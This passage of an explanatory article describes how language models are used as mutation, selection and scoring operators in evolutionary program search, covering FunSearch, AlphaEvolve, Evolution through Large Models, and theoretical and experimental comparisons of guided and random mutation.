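# Foundation models as mutation and selection operators in evolutionary search

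## How evolutionary search works and what the designer controls in it

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods that look for good solutions to a problem by keeping a set of candidates, making altered copies, scoring the copies and choosing some of them as parents for the next round. Engineers and scientists have used these methods for decades, in fields including industrial design and the natural sciences. Since about 2022, researchers have used foundation models for parts of this process. These are large models pretrained on broad data rather than built for the task at hand, such as language models or models that relate images to text. A foundation model may write the altered copies, judge the results or draft the scoring rule. People, or code that people wrote, used to do all of this, so using a foundation model for any of these steps raises the question of whether the designers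 of a search (the people who set it up) still decide what counts as a good result.

### The loop

Bin packing is a convenient example. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program has to put each item into a bin of fixed capacity before the next one comes, using as few bins as possible. Each candidate in the search is a short program that applies a rule for choosing each item's bin. In this example, every bin holds 10 units and the search starts from the rule "use the earliest-opened bin that has room".

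The variation operator makes a new candidate by changing one existing candidate (mutation) or combining several (recombination, or crossover). Here a mutation replaces one word of the rule, which becomes "use the fullest bin that has room". The evaluator, the code that applies the fitness criterion, then runs both rules on the same items and counts the bins. For items of size 5, 7, 3 and 5, in that order, both rules open one bin for the first 5 and another for the 7. The original rule then puts the 3 in with the 5, which leaves only 2 units free there, so the last 5 needs a third bin. The mutated rule puts the 3 in with the 7, which fills that bin exactly and leaves room for the last 5 in the other, so it needs only two bins.

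That result depends on the list. With items of 5, 6, 2, 4 and 3, the original rule fills two bins exactly and the mutated rule needs three. Over both lists, each rule uses five bins. The choice of test lists is therefore as much a part of the fitness criterion as counting bins, although it is easier to overlook.

Scored candidates go into the archive, the stored set from which the search draws parents. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *When Large Language Models Meet Evolutionary Algorithms*, name two common ways to draw them, tournament and rank selection. Tournament selection picks a few candidates at random and copies the best of them. Rank selection sorts all the candidates and gives the higher places a better chance. Either way, a middling rule can still be copied, which is useful because it may be one edit away from a very good one. The search then goes back to variation and repeats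 until it meets a target or uses up its budget. Wang and colleagues observe that, in principle, the process needs only candidates and their fitness. Nobody has to know why a rule packs well, so the method can be used on problems that its designers cannot solve themselves, but the results also depend heavily on the score.

Three variants of this scheme are common in work with foundation models. One is genetic programming, in which the candidates are programs, as they are here. Its classic form stores each program as a tree of operations, mutates it by replacing a branch, and recombines two parents by swapping branches. Because random changes usually break ordinary code, designers restrict the trees to a small set of building blocks that fit together in any order.

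Islands are separate sub-populations that evolve side by side and occasionally exchange a few candidates. If one candidate takes over an island, the other islands still hold different ones, so the search is less likely to settle early on a mediocre answer.

MAP-Elites is the standard algorithm for quality-diversity search, which keeps the best candidate of each kind instead of a single best. The designer chooses a few measurable features, such as the length of the packing program and the number of bins it leaves part-filled, and divides their ranges into cells. A new candidate enters the archive if its cell is empty or it scores higher than the candidate already there. A long program therefore never competes with a short one. The designer's choice of features determines which differences the search preserves.

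### Blind and guided variation

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that blind variation followed by selective retention underlies every real gain in knowledge, from organic evolution to scientific thought. His last paper, published posthumously in Evolution and Cognition (1997), restated the argument. The process requires a source of variation, a consistent way of selecting, and a mechanism that preserves and reproduces what is selected. Campbell called the variation blind in the sense that real gains go beyond what anyone could have foreseen. In his account, successful explorations began as blindly as failed ones, and the environment determined which succeeded.

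Campbell never required blind variation to be random, though readers have often taken "blind" to mean that. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, a prolific defender of the theory, concedes in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022) that he once made this mistake himself. He notes that Campbell gave examples and a few criteria instead of a precise definition. A search that tried every possible packing rule in alphabetical order, for example, would be blind but not random.

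Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, uses a stricter definition from evolutionary biology, under which variation is undirected when the factors that decide which variants survive have no influence on which variants arise. Her formal version comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Let *u* be the probability of a mutation from A to a, *v* the probability of the reverse mutation, and *w* fitness. Mutation is directed if *u* > *v* *because* *w*(a) > *w*(A). A difference in mutation probabilities is therefore not enough. Suppose that a random editor draws its words from a list in which "fullest" occurs three times and "earliest" once. It will turn earliest-bin rules into fullest-bin rules more often than the reverse. Even if fullest-bin rules pack better, the editor is still blind, because the word counts have nothing to do with packing. For the same reason,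 Kronfeldner objects to Campbell's 1960 statement that correct trials are no more likely than incorrect ones. It suggests that all variants must be equally likely, but biology has never required that, and mutation rates differ from one part of a genome to another.

Guided variation is more likely than blind variation to move toward what the proposer expects to score well. For example, a programmer who knows that small leftover gaps waste space might edit the packing rule to avoid them. Kronfeldner's own example is August Kekulé, the chemist who proposed that the benzene molecule forms a ring. His knowledge of chemistry helped him both produce the idea and evaluate it. She describes this as a partial coupling of variation and selection. If the coupling were total, every new variant would be an improvement and selection would be unnecessary. With partial coupling, a search still has to test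 its proposals.

Simonton and Kronfeldner disagree about whether blindness comes in degrees. Kronfeldner defines blindness as the absence of any guidance, so only guidance comes in degrees. Simonton measures blindness by how little the proposer knew beforehand about an idea's usefulness, so an idea can be partly blind and partly guided. He uses three numbers between 0 and 1: the idea's initial probability *p*, its usefulness *u*, and the proposer's prior knowledge of that usefulness, here *k*. He calculates "sightedness" as *p* × *u* × *k* and creativity as (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *k*), so an idea with *p* = 0.5, *u* = 1 and *k* = 0.5 scores 0.25 on both. Kronfeldner thinks much of the dispute is about words, since both camps accept that prior knowledge shapes what people propose. Her definition is more useful for classifying operators because it separates random edits from informed ones,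 although an informed edit can still be a guess, which Simonton's measure takes into account.

Before foundation models, most evolutionary computation varied candidates blindly. Lecture notes from the University of Virginia list the hand-coded operators of classical systems as bit flips, crossover and grammar-based edits. Wang and colleagues point out that crossover itself takes no account of fitness. Genetic algorithms and genetic programming usually use random numbers to make their variation blind.

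Campbell's theory allows for guidance. He treated processes that shortcut blind search as stores of knowledge gained through earlier blind search. It seems reasonable to extend this to a language model, which tends to write plausible code because it learned from text that people produced after their own trial and error. But such shortcuts can also rule out valid solutions. The blog post *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020) quotes Campbell on the Logic Theorist, an early theorem-proving program that kept only steps that made a formula look more like the goal. This cut the search enormously, but it also excluded roundabout proofs that begin by moving away from the goal.

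A constraint differs from guidance because it narrows the range of variants without directing them toward the present problem. If the building blocks of a packing program cannot refer to the previous item, for example, the search will never produce a rule that uses it, however good that rule might be. Kronfeldner draws the corresponding distinction in biology, where an animal that has evolved a half-wing is very unlikely to grow an arm in its place. A foundation model probably provides both guidance and constraint, since the task description in its prompt steers its proposals and patterns learned from its training data make some proposals very rare.

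### Five jobs for a foundation model

The loop contains five jobs that a foundation model can take over, singly or in combination.

| Job | Ordinary search for a packing rule | With a foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing changes | Code swaps one piece of the rule at random | The model reads the rule and writes a new version |
| Choosing parents | A tournament picks among scored rules | The model picks the rules that look most promising |
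| Scoring | Code counts the bins | The model reads the rule or its results and gives a verdict |
| Deciding what to keep | Fixed code compares scores within each cell | The model decides whether a rule is new enough to store |
| Writing the criterion | The designer specifies the count and the test lists | The model drafts the scoring code or the test lists |

The designer's role depends on which job the language model does. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, language models propose changes to programs and people supply the evaluation. OMNI uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting enough to pursue. When one model both proposes and scores, it draws on the same knowledge for both, so an error that makes it propose a bad rule may also make it approve that rule.

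Designers delegated the scoring of candidates before foundation models existed. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (Togelius, Khalifa and colleagues, 2023) explains that designers of game levels did so because judging a level often requires playing it, and code that makes this judgement is hard to write. Some systems therefore use an artificial player to test each level, others use a learned model of quality, and others rely on a human player's judgement. Foundation models broaden this approach because one model can evaluate levels, packing rules or pictures without being trained for the purpose.

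### Four questions about designer control

Designer control is the degree to which the people who set up a search write, apply and can change the criterion for what the search copies. It has several parts, and a designer can lose one while keeping the rest.

In the packing example, the designer writes the selection criterion by choosing to count bins and by choosing the lists. Even in older systems, the designer can set the criterion less directly. When players of a game pick which evolved items they like, the designer has written only the rule that the players' choices count. POET, a system that evolves obstacle courses together with the simulated walkers that cross them, keeps a new course only if it is neither too hard nor too easy for the current walkers and sufficiently unlike the courses in its pool. People wrote that rule, but whether a given course passes can change as the walkers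 improve.

Code that counts bins applies the criterion the same way every time, but a model told to "prefer simple rules that pack tightly" may weigh the two demands differently from one call to the next. Even a criterion applied exactly as written can reward the wrong result. If the evaluator doesn't check capacity, the rule "put everything in the first bin" gets a perfect score. Getting a high score through a gap in the evaluator is called evaluator exploitation, and it happened in evolutionary searches long before language models. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of blocks in a simulated physical world and rewarded them for speed. He had to let each body settle before measuring, because a creature could otherwise reach a high speed by falling over.

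Both the selection criterion and the variation operator determine how a population changes. If the packing programs average 8 lines and the criterion favours short ones, the chosen parents might average 6. If the operator then tends to add special cases, so that the offspring average 9 lines, selection has lowered the average by 2 and variation has raised it by 3, and the programs get longer even though the criterion favours short ones. This systematic difference between offspring and parents is called transmission bias. Hand-coded operators can have it too, but the designer can inspect the few lines of code that cause it, whereas a pretrained model's bias comes from data that the designer usually did not choose. When variation is blind, selection alone sets the direction of improvement. Strongly guided variation also influences that direction, which helps the designer only as long as the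 operator's bias agrees with the criterion.

In ordinary evolutionary computation, the loop does not edit the scoring code, and the designer can change the selection criterion or stop the copying. For example, a designer who finds that evolved packing rules ignore bin capacity can halt the run, add a capacity check to the scoring code, rescore the archive and restart the search. This control helps only if the designer notices the fault, and it weakens if the loop can edit the scoring code.

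In ordinary evolutionary computation, the designer writes the selection criterion and the code that applies it, chooses the variation operator, and can stop the search. Bad results mostly occur because the designer failed to write down what they wanted.

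## How a language model writes mutations of programs

A language model can write the variations in an evolutionary search while ordinary code carries out the other steps. Researchers at OpenAI described this approach in 2022 as Evolution through Large Models. Google DeepMind followed with FunSearch in 2023 and AlphaEvolve in 2025. In all three systems, people supply the evaluator. The systems differ most in how much information about earlier scores the model receives when it writes a change.

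### One round of the search

The listing below shows one round, simplified from the loop that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) give in *AlphaEvolve*.

```
parent, others = archive.select()       # code favours programs that scored well
prompt = task + others + parent + their scores
edit   = model.write(prompt)            # the language model's step
child  = apply(edit, parent)            # drop the child if the edit does not fit
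for test in tests:                      # the designer's tests, cheapest first
    results[test] = run(child, test)
    if results[test] is poor: drop the child and stop
archive.add(child, results)             # code decides where the child goes
```

In the packing example, one pass might start with an archive that holds the rules "use the earliest-opened bin that has room" and "use the fullest bin that has room", which each need five bins over the two test lists. The prompt contains both rules, their scores and a request for a better rule. The model might return an edit that combines the two rules: "use a bin that the item fills exactly; if there is none, use the earliest-opened bin that has room".

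The code applies the edit and runs the child on the first list (5, 7, 3, 5). The 3 fills the bin with the 7, and the last 5 fills the bin with the first 5, so the child uses two bins. On the second list (5, 6, 2, 4, 3), the 2 fills no bin exactly and joins the 5. The 4 then fills the bin with the 6, and the 3 fills the bin with the 5 and the 2. The child uses four bins across both lists and enters the archive. Each list adds up to 20 units, so no rule can use fewer than four, and the designer would have to add harder lists before the search could improve further.

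Swapping one word could not have produced this rule in a single step, because the edit adds both a condition and a fallback. The main argument for using a language model was its ability to make several connected changes at once.

### Evolution through Large Models

Programmers who keep their code on sites such as GitHub save each change as a diff, a record of the lines they removed and added, with a commit message describing it. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, used a model with 300 million parameters trained on such records. Given a file and a commit message, the model predicts the diff that a programmer might have written.

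The team used it to evolve Python programs that describe two-dimensional walking robots, made of point masses joined by oscillating springs. The prompt for each mutation contained the parent program and one of three messages: "Changed make_walker function" (40% of the time), "Changed parameters in make_walker function" (30%) or "Small change to make_walker function" (30%). The model returned a diff. Code applied the diff, ran the new program to get a list of masses and springs, and passed the list to a physics simulator, which measured how far the robot travelled over flat ground in a fixed time. A diff that did not apply, or a program that did not run, produced no robot.

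The archive was a MAP-Elites grid that divided the robots' height, width and mass into 12 intervals each, giving 1,728 cells. The code picked each parent from a random occupied cell.

This prompt did not include how far the parent had walked. Kronfeldner defines variation as directed only if fitness influences which variants arise, and by that definition these mutations look more constrained than directed. Training on human edits made working code likely, and the name "make_walker" hinted at the program's purpose, but the model had no information about which robots did well.

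Lehman and colleagues started from four simple hand-written programs and ran the search three times from each, with 1,024,000 evaluations per run. Runs from nearly all the starting programs filled most of the grid. Runs that began with a square robot spread more slowly, because the program needed loops or functions that call one another to produce heavy robots, and these took time to appear.

After a first set of runs, the team trained the model further on the diffs that the grid had accepted, so selection in earlier runs now influenced which changes the model proposed. The retrained model filled more cells, reached a higher total score and wrote more diffs that applied and ran. Nine runs with it yielded about 280,000 programs that met a minimum standard for their cells. The team used these programs to train further models, which learned to write a suitable robot for a given terrain.

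The researchers still had to look at the robots, because the distance score did not distinguish chaotic movement from a steadier gait. One starting program, built around a circle of masses, scored well on both quality and diversity, but many of its descendants moved chaotically in ways that seemed to suit only flat ground. The researchers left these runs out of the later training data.

The researchers compared a language model with ordinary genetic-programming mutation on small repair tasks. In the main task, the correct function adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. The researchers inserted one to five bugs. The first four each misnamed a variable, and the fifth changed the two to a three. Each operator had to fix all the bugs in a single mutation. The genetic-programming operator's success rate fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and with five bugs it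 made no correct repair in 100,000 attempts. The language model's success rate dropped noticeably only at the fifth bug, which was of a different kind, and even then it made some correct repairs.

The fall is exponential because the chances of fixing each bug multiply. If a random edit had a 1 in 20 chance of fixing any one bug, and the fixes were independent, the chance of fixing five at once would be 1 in 3.2 million. A model that recognises the misnamed variables can correct them together. A second task, fixing a quadratic formula with up to two wrong signs, gave a similar result.

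The random operator was basic, although the team tuned its mutation rate and restricted it to the type of edit the bugs required. The language model also had the commit message "Fixed bugs" and a comment describing what the function should do, neither of which a random operator can use. The tests therefore show that the model can make several coordinated changes to familiar code, but not how much faster it evolves robots, because the paper reports no robot run with random mutation.

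### FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduces FunSearch, in which the model writes only one function of each program. The designer writes an evaluation function and the rest of the program, called the skeleton. For bin packing, the evolving function gives each bin a priority for each item in turn, and the skeleton puts the item in the bin with the highest priority. The team found that a skeleton usually improved results, since the model did not have to rewrite known parts of the program and risk breaking them.

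The prompt contains two versions of the evolving function from the same island. Code sorts them by score, labels the worse one version 0 and the better one version 1, and adds a function header for version 2, which the model completes. The prompt leaves out the scores themselves, but the order gives the model a direction of improvement to continue. Two examples worked better than one, and adding more helped only slightly.

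The team used Codey, a code model from Google, without further training, and drew about a million samples. They chose a fast model over a more capable one and found that the choice had little effect on the results. They thought the model used little knowledge of the problem and mainly supplied varied, syntactically correct programs that occasionally contained an interesting idea.

Evaluators run each new program on a set of inputs and discard it if it exceeds its time or memory limit or returns an invalid answer. The rest go back to the island that their parents came from. Within each island, programs with identical scores on every input form a cluster, and the code picks a cluster *i* with probability

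*P*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*),

where *s*ᵢ is the cluster's score and *T* is a temperature that controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. With two clusters that score 10 and 12, the better one has a 73% chance at *T* = 2 and an 88% chance at *T* = 1. The temperature falls as the island gains programs and returns to its starting value at regular intervals, so the search alternates between trying many clusters and concentrating on the best. Within a cluster, shorter programs have a better chance.

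Every four hours, the code clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the top program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This ends searches that are stuck and lets promising ones run longer.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are collections of vectors with entries 0, 1 or 2 in which no three different vectors add up to zero modulo 3. The skeleton starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority vector that does not break this rule, so a bad priority function produces a small set but never an invalid one. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 vectors, larger than any known at the time, although only 4 of 140 runs reached that size.

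A related quantity, the cap set capacity, measures how fast the largest cap sets grow with the number of dimensions. Mathematicians had shown that it is between 2.2180 and 2.756. FunSearch first raised the lower bound to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program and noticed that it split the twelve coordinates into four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within any group left the construction unchanged. They restricted the search to the much smaller space of constructions with this kind of symmetry and raised the bound to 2.2202, so most of the gain came after people had interpreted the code and changed the search.

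In bin packing, FunSearch started from best fit, which puts each item in the fullest bin that has room. First fit puts each item in the earliest-opened bin that has room. The figures are the number of bins each method used beyond a theoretical minimum.

| Test set | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 (smallest standard set) | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR4 (largest standard set) | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
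| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

For the standard sets, the search used only generated problems of OR1's size, so the larger gain on OR4 shows that the rule works beyond its training problems. Several evolved rules use the fullest bin only when the item fits very tightly. Otherwise they usually choose a bin that will have more space left, which avoids small gaps that no later item can fill. The combined rule in the worked example above follows a similar principle.

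These results describe the state of the two problems in December 2023, not today's records. DeepMind has since replaced FunSearch with AlphaEvolve, which it has applied to a harder form of bin packing in its data centres.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve can edit whole files in any programming language, whereas FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines of Python. The designer supplies a working program, marks the blocks that the model may edit, and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. FunSearch required each evaluation to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of model samples where FunSearch needed millions, so it can spend about 100 hours of computing on evaluating a single candidate.

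A typical AlphaEvolve prompt includes several earlier programs with their scores, the current program, instructions and, optionally, background material such as equations or research papers. In an example that Novikov and colleagues print, the current program is an image classifier with 86.2% accuracy and an earlier one reached 79.6%. The model replies that the network is too simple, then gives a series of edits that add layers and change the training method. Each edit consists of the exact lines to find and the lines to replace them with. For a short program, the model can return the full text instead.

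Designers can list alternative wordings for parts of the prompt, and the code picks among them at random to increase variety. A model can also propose prompt instructions, which evolve in a separate database alongside the programs. In the 2025 version, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote many proposals quickly, and the stronger but slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed better ones.

AlphaEvolve tests candidate programs in stages, and only those that do well advance. For example, if a full test took 100 hours, testing 1,000 candidates would take 100,000 hours, but a one-hour first stage that rejected 95% of them would cut the total to 6,000 hours. The designer can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as simplicity, and either include the grade among a program's scores or use it to reject programs.

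The database combines ideas from MAP-Elites and island models. It can keep programs that do well on different measures, and Novikov and colleagues found that using several measures often improved the result even when they cared about only one. They suggest this is because programs that do well on different measures tend to have different structures, which gives the model more varied examples.

#### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

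The ordinary method of multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of entries. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications, and applying his method twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 49. The entries can themselves be blocks of a larger matrix, so the reduction compounds when the method is applied repeatedly. The number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n^2.807 with 49 multiplications and as n^2.792 with 48.

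AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying 4×4 complex matrices with 48 scalar multiplications. The programs it evolved used numerical optimisation to search for multiplication methods, and the first was a standard program of this kind. The evaluator ran each program on several matrix sizes from several random starting points, and recorded the fewest multiplications found and how often the program reached that number. It also rounded every coefficient to a whole or half number, so any method that passed was exact.

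Fifteen mutations turned the starting program into the successful one. They changed the optimiser, the starting values and the loss function, which the numerical optimisation tries to minimise. The model therefore rewrote an objective inside the candidate program, but it could not edit the code for the outer criterion, the number of multiplications in an exact method.

Novikov and colleagues presented the result as the first improvement on Strassen in this setting in 56 years. However, Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, credit Igor Kaporin with a 2024 method that uses complex numbers and also needs 48 multiplications. Kaporin's method differs from AlphaEvolve's. Moran and colleagues proved that none of the standard transformations between equivalent methods turns Kaporin's into one that uses only real numbers. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic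 (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, had already found such a transformation for AlphaEvolve's method. Their version uses only rational coefficients and works in any number system in which one can divide by 2. An earlier DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, had reached 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

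Later work has made the method more practical. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) gives a version with smaller rounding errors. Speed also depends on the number of additions and scalings. The first rational version needed 315 of them, and *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to 204. The total operation count fell from about 10.84 n^2.7925 to 7.375 n^2.7925, compared with about 6 n^2.8074 for a common form of Strassen's method.

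By these leading terms, the first rational version would outperform Strassen's method only for matrices more than 10^17 entries wide, and the new one only above a width of about a million. If both methods first convert the matrices to a more convenient form, the constants fall to about 5.67 and 5, and the threshold falls to a few thousand, not counting the operations needed for the conversion.

The same search improved on the best known methods for 14 matrix sizes. On a separate set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

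#### Ablations

Novikov and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time to see how much each contributed. On the matrix task they tried five reduced versions:

- a single small model instead of the mixture;
- no background information in the prompt;
- no evolving instructions;
- permission to edit only the loss function;
- no evolution, so that the model always received the original program.

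The full system did better than each reduced version for the same computing budget, averaged over three runs. On a second task, which asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size, only the versions without background information and without evolution were tested, and both did worse. These results favour keeping earlier programs in the loop, at least on these two tasks, though other comparisons raise doubts about whether a population is always necessary. None of the reduced versions replaced the language model with random mutation, so they do not measure how much the model itself contributes.

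#### Deployed uses

Google used an early version of AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. This is a bin-packing problem with two quantities, because each job needs both processor time and memory. The evaluator simulated the data centres using records of past workloads, and the team then tested the best rule on recent workloads that the search had not seen. Google introduced the rule across all its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of their computing capacity, which would otherwise sit idle. Because the rule only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found to have room, a poor rule could waste capacity but could not overfill a machine, even if the evaluator had scored it highly.

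AlphaEvolve worked under a similar limit when it sped up an important matrix operation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. It could change only how the operation divided its work, not the underlying arithmetic. It also made the attention calculation, a widely used part of language models, 32% faster in one configuration. Code compared each change with the original on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

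By 2026 AlphaEvolve was used for more than Google's own machines. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from May, describes the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. It also reports that the system reduced the extra data that one of Google's main databases writes to storage by 20%. With its help, Google reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%, and the logistics company FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4%. In July the product manager Tom Beyer announced in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (2026) that all Google Cloud customers could use the system. A customer provides a baseline algorithm and a set of goals.

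Developers outside Google have written open-source systems with a similar design, including OpenEvolve and CodeEvolve. Users can inspect and change the code that selects parents and stores programs.

### Which jobs the designer keeps

Of the five jobs in the loop, the language model takes over one completely in each system.

| Job | Evolution through Large Models | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
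| Proposing changes | Model, from one program and a short message | Model, from two programs in order of score | Models, from several programs, their scores and background text |
| Choosing parents | Code picks a random occupied cell | Code favours high scores and short programs | Code balances high scores and variety |
| Scoring | Physics simulator | Designer's evaluation code | Designer's evaluation code, with optional grades from a model |
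| Deciding what to keep | Code keeps the best robot in each cell | Code keeps valid programs until an island reset | Code manages the database |
| Writing the criterion | Designer | Designer | Designer |

The model takes part in selection only through the optional grades. When a designer asks for "simple" programs, the model's grades determine which programs count as simple. The grades have little influence if they only break ties between programs with equal measured scores, but if they can reject a program outright, they partly control which programs the search can copy.

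These systems are useful only for problems where the designer can score the programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues recommend FunSearch for problems with a fast evaluator, a score that reflects partial progress, and a part of the program that the search can change separately. In 2023 they excluded theorem proving because they saw no clear way to score an unfinished proof. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments. The search will also reward any program that exploits a gap in the evaluator.

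## What guided mutation gains over random mutation

A search that uses a language model can succeed because the model proposes good changes, because selection keeps the best of them, or because the designer set the problem up well. Nobody can tell from a record-setting result alone which of these mattered most. Researchers have studied this question mathematically and with experiments that change one part of a search at a time.

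### A mathematical model of guided search

*Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (Brandenberger, Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) describes a search as a series of moves, each of which is a mutation, a recombination or a generation, which writes a candidate from scratch. Each move uses part of a budget, and a policy chooses the next move based on the results so far. The paper studies how high any policy can raise the expected score of its best candidate within that budget.

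In their simplest example, a candidate is a number and its score is that number. Generation draws from N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Mutation turns *x* into μ*x* + σ*Z*, where *Z* is a fresh draw from the same curve. So μ is the share of the parent's score that an average child keeps, and σ measures how widely children scatter. If the search uses only generation and mutation, its long-run progress depends on one number:

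α = min{1, (1 − μ)/σ}

A fresh candidate must score *u* standard deviations above average to beat a current best score of *u*. A child of the best candidate needs a draw (1 − μ)*u*/σ standard deviations above average, so α measures how far above average the draw must be for the easier of the two moves. The best of *n* draws is about √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above average (using natural logarithms), and progress slows where the easier move requires more than that. The table gives the result for σ = 0.5.

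| Mutation | α | Growth of the best score over *n* tries |
|---|---|---|
| None (fresh candidates only) | 1 | √(2 log *n*) |
| μ = 0.9 | 0.2 | 5√(2 log *n*) |
| μ = 1 | 0 | in proportion to *n* |
| μ = 1.05 | −0.1 | exponential |

With μ = 0.9, a child scores a tenth lower than its parent on average, but in the long run the search still reaches five times the score of fresh sampling. This is because the scatter occasionally produces a better child, which the search keeps. Mutation stops helping when the average loss, 1 − μ, is large compared with the scatter, σ. For example, with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.4, (1 − μ)/σ is 1.25, so α is 1 and the search does no better than fresh sampling.

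The formulas hold only for large *n*. At 1,000 tries, √(2 log *n*) is 3.7, but the best of 1,000 fresh draws averages about 3.2. For μ = 0.9, the formula gives 18.6, but a rough calculation gives a best achievable score near 11, because the search has to improve in small steps.

When μ = 1, mutation is neutral on average, so this case shows how much selection contributes. If the search always mutates its latest candidate, good or bad, the highest score in 1,000 tries averages about 12. If it makes two children at a time and continues from the better one, each pair adds about 0.28, and 1,000 tries add about 141, nearly all of it from selection. When μ = 1.05, the average child scores higher than its parent if the parent's score is positive. The expected score then grows exponentially even if the search keeps every child, reaching about 130 times its starting value after 100 mutations.

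Real scores have limits, so exponential growth could describe only an early stretch of a search. In the packing example, no rule can use fewer than four bins. Improving a program probably also gets harder for a language model as the program gets better. In the mathematical model, μ would start above 1 and later fall below it, and selection would matter more towards the end.

### When a search needs a varied pool

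The bell-curve example needs only one good parent, but Brandenberger and colleagues also construct a puzzle in which a search must keep many candidates. The target is a hidden string of *n* bits. Each candidate is a clue that lists some positions in the string and states whether they hold an odd or even number of 1s. Generation produces a random clue, and recombination merges two clues into one. For example, if positions 1 and 2 hold an odd number of 1s and positions 2 and 3 hold an even number, then positions 1 and 3 must hold an odd number. A clue scores 1 if its positions are exactly those where the string has a 1, and 0 otherwise.

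Brandenberger and colleagues prove that a policy that can store only *w* clues needs a number of tries proportional to *w* + 2^(*n* − *w*) for a good chance of success, where *n* is the length of the string in bits. Ignoring the constant factor, a 20-bit string takes about 20 tries with a pool of 20 clues, about 1,000 with a pool of 10 and about 33,000 with a pool of 5. Merging *w* clues can produce at most 2^*w* of the 2^*n* possible clues, so a policy with a small pool has to wait for a fresh clue that happens to let it reach the target by merging.

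The same argument applies to islands. If each island supplies clues about a different part of the string, the policy has to keep enough clues from every island. Unlike the puzzle, however, program search usually gives partial credit, and its clues usually don't combine perfectly. The theorem shows that a varied pool can be essential, but not how often practical searches need one.

In another construction, a policy has to use generation, recombination and mutation. The target is a point at half height in a square, close to the left edge. Generation almost always returns the bottom left corner and occasionally the bottom right. Recombination gives a point on the bottom edge midway between its parents, and mutation moves a point up slightly. A policy must generate both corners, recombine repeatedly to get close to the left edge, and then mutate repeatedly to reach half height. A policy that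 uses any of these moves too little scores well below the best achievable score.

### Replacing the model with a random operator

Few studies directly compare guided with random mutation. Neither the repair tests by Lehman and colleagues nor AlphaEvolve's ablations tried a random operator in a complete search. *EvoMO-SR* (Rossetti, Bäck and colleagues, 2026) tested one on symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a set of data. A small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, writes the structure of each formula, a numerical optimiser fits its coefficients, and code keeps the formulas with the best trade-offs between accuracy and length.

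The team replaced the model's mutations with the random branch replacement of classic genetic programming, and also tried a hybrid that alternated the two. Selection and coefficient fitting stayed the same. In five runs on each of two problems about oscillating systems, the model's mutations produced the more accurate formulas.

Part of the advantage came from information that a random operator cannot use. On one problem, for example, the prompt described the variables as the position and velocity of a driven, damped nonlinear oscillator. Guided mutation is mainly meant to use such knowledge, but results on two problems from familiar physics are weak evidence about unfamiliar ones.

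Rossetti and colleagues also compared the whole system with established genetic-programming tools, allowing each about 1,000 candidate formulas. On 44 physics problems, the system's typical error was about 700 times smaller than that of GPGomea, the most accurate of those tools. The 1,000-formula limit matters because classical searches usually rely on very large numbers of fast evaluations. The limit is realistic when testing a candidate is slow, and guided mutation then has a clear advantage. But when testing is fast, a random operator could make many more attempts in the time one model call takes, and this comparison doesn't cover that case.

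### Keeping the model and removing selection

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ran the opposite experiment, keeping the language model and dropping most of the evolutionary algorithm. Their first baseline, random sampling, generates many programs independently and takes the best. The second, sequential sampling, generates programs in batches. After the first batch, each prompt also includes a few programs from the previous batch, with their scores, picked at random from those that ran. Neither baseline favours high-scoring programs as parents.

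They compared the baselines mainly with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. For machine-learning competitions, they used AIDE, which was designed for them. The last two columns show the number of problems on which each baseline matched or beat the evolutionary system.

| Domain | Budget | Evolutionary system | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
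| Optimisation contests | 50 programs per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
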